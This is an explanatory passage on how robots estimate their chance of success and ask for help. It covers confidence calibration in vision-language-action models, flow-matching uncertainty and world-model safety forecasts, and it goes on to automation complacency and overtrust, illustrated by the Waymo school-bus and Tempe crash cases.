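A robot that asks a person for help can get a wrong answer. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to the NTSB. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash. The car asked at the right moment, but the wrong answer still led it to pass the bus. If assistants are wrong once in 100 questions, and one wrong answer in 50 leads to a collision, the collision rate after asking is 0.0002, twice the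 warehouse threshold.

A robot needs a usable estimate of its chance of success before it can ask for help at the right moment. Vision-language-action models don't normally provide one. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) built one for four such models by averaging the probabilities each model assigned to the components of its chosen movement, such as turning the wrist and closing the gripper. These probabilities concern the next movement rather than the whole task, so Zollo and Zemel had to test whether they matched task success rates.

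Averaging the confidence over several wordings of an instruction, such as "pick up the coffee cup" and "grab the mug", consistently reduced the calibration error. The models were also systematically too confident about some components and not confident enough about others. Zollo and Zemel therefore corrected each component separately with

$$\tilde p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha p+\beta)}}$$

where $p$ is the original probability, $\tilde p$ is the corrected one, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from trials with known outcomes. With $\alpha = 4$ and $\beta = -2.75$, for example, 0.9 becomes 0.70 and 0.6 becomes 0.41. The robot moves exactly as before, and only its stated confidence changes. All the tests were in simulation, on models that had received extra training for the tasks, and Zollo and Zemel say that real robots will need substantial further work.

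World models can warn of danger further ahead. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) predicted whether a small camera-driven racing car would stay on its track. A world model forecast the camera's future images, and a second network classified them as safe or unsafe. Over long horizons, this worked better than predicting safety directly from past images. But forecast errors build up over a rollout and can make the second network miscalibrated. The team adjusted that network during use, without labelled outcomes, and reported that it stayed accurate when conditions changed. The conformal guarantee again assumes exchangeable cases.

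Many newer robot policies use *flow matching*, which starts from random numbers and shifts them in small steps until they form a movement. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, trained a few versions of a policy and measured how much their shifts differed. For two versions, the disagreement is

$$D = \int_0^1 \frac{s}{1-s}\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert u_1 - u_2 \rVert^2 \, ds$$

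Here $s$ runs from 0 at the random start to 1 at the finished movement, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the directions in which the two versions shift the numbers. The fraction $s/(1-s)$ gives the most weight to differences near the end. Large disagreement suggests that the policy lacks data for the situation. The disagreement measure detected failures with an accuracy 8 percentage points higher than existing methods. Using it to choose which demonstrations to collect from people raised the average success rate on three real tasks from 39 to 47 percent with the same number of demonstrations. Versions trained on the same data can still make the same mistake, in which case they will agree.

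None of this evidence comes close to showing that a robot meets a collision threshold of 0.0001. Even 500 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 0.6 percent, which is 60 times the threshold. The methods suit decisions where failure is common and does little harm, such as whether to ask before picking up a cup. For collisions with people, they can be one of several layers of protection in a safety case.

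### People who trust a robot too much

One such layer is a human supervisor, who may stop paying attention. The driver in Tempe was streaming a television show on her phone, and looked down from about six seconds before the crash until one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force, and called her distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*. Uber had recently gone from two people per car to one. It rarely checked the videos of its drivers, though its checks had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy in under a year.

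A more reliable robot can cause more collisions if its supervisor becomes less attentive. Suppose a robot makes a dangerous mistake on one crossing in 1,000 and its supervisor catches 95 percent of these mistakes, which leaves one collision in 20,000 crossings. Engineers then reduce the mistakes to one in 5,000. The supervisor now rarely sees a mistake, gets bored and catches only half. The collision rate doubles to one in 10,000. Multiplying the robot's failure rate by the supervisor's assumes the two are independent, the same assumption that failed for the dusty sensors.

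People can also trust a robot after seeing it fail. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot lead 26 people, one at a time, to a meeting room. The robot performed badly on the way for half of them. The experimenters then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. All 26 followed the robot rather than leaving by the door they had come in through. They may have assumed that no experimenter would put them in real danger, so the result may overstate how readily people would follow a robot in a real fire. Even so, the study gives little reason to expect people to adjust their trust after a single failure.

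The evidence is mixed on whether explanations make trust more accurate by giving people something to check, and much of it concerns software advisers, not robots. In a 2019 study of a robot that opened medicine bottles, Mark Edmonds and colleagues found that live displays of its decisions and of the forces on its hand raised trust more than a written summary did. But the kinds of explanation that raised trust most weren't necessarily based on the parts of the system that contributed most to performance. Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's advice whether or not it was correct.

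Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations made people solving mazes rely less on an AI system's wrong advice when checking the advice with the explanation was much easier than solving the maze themselves. This suggests that a close-up of the bus's stop arm would help a remote assistant more than a paragraph about why the car classified the bus as finished loading.
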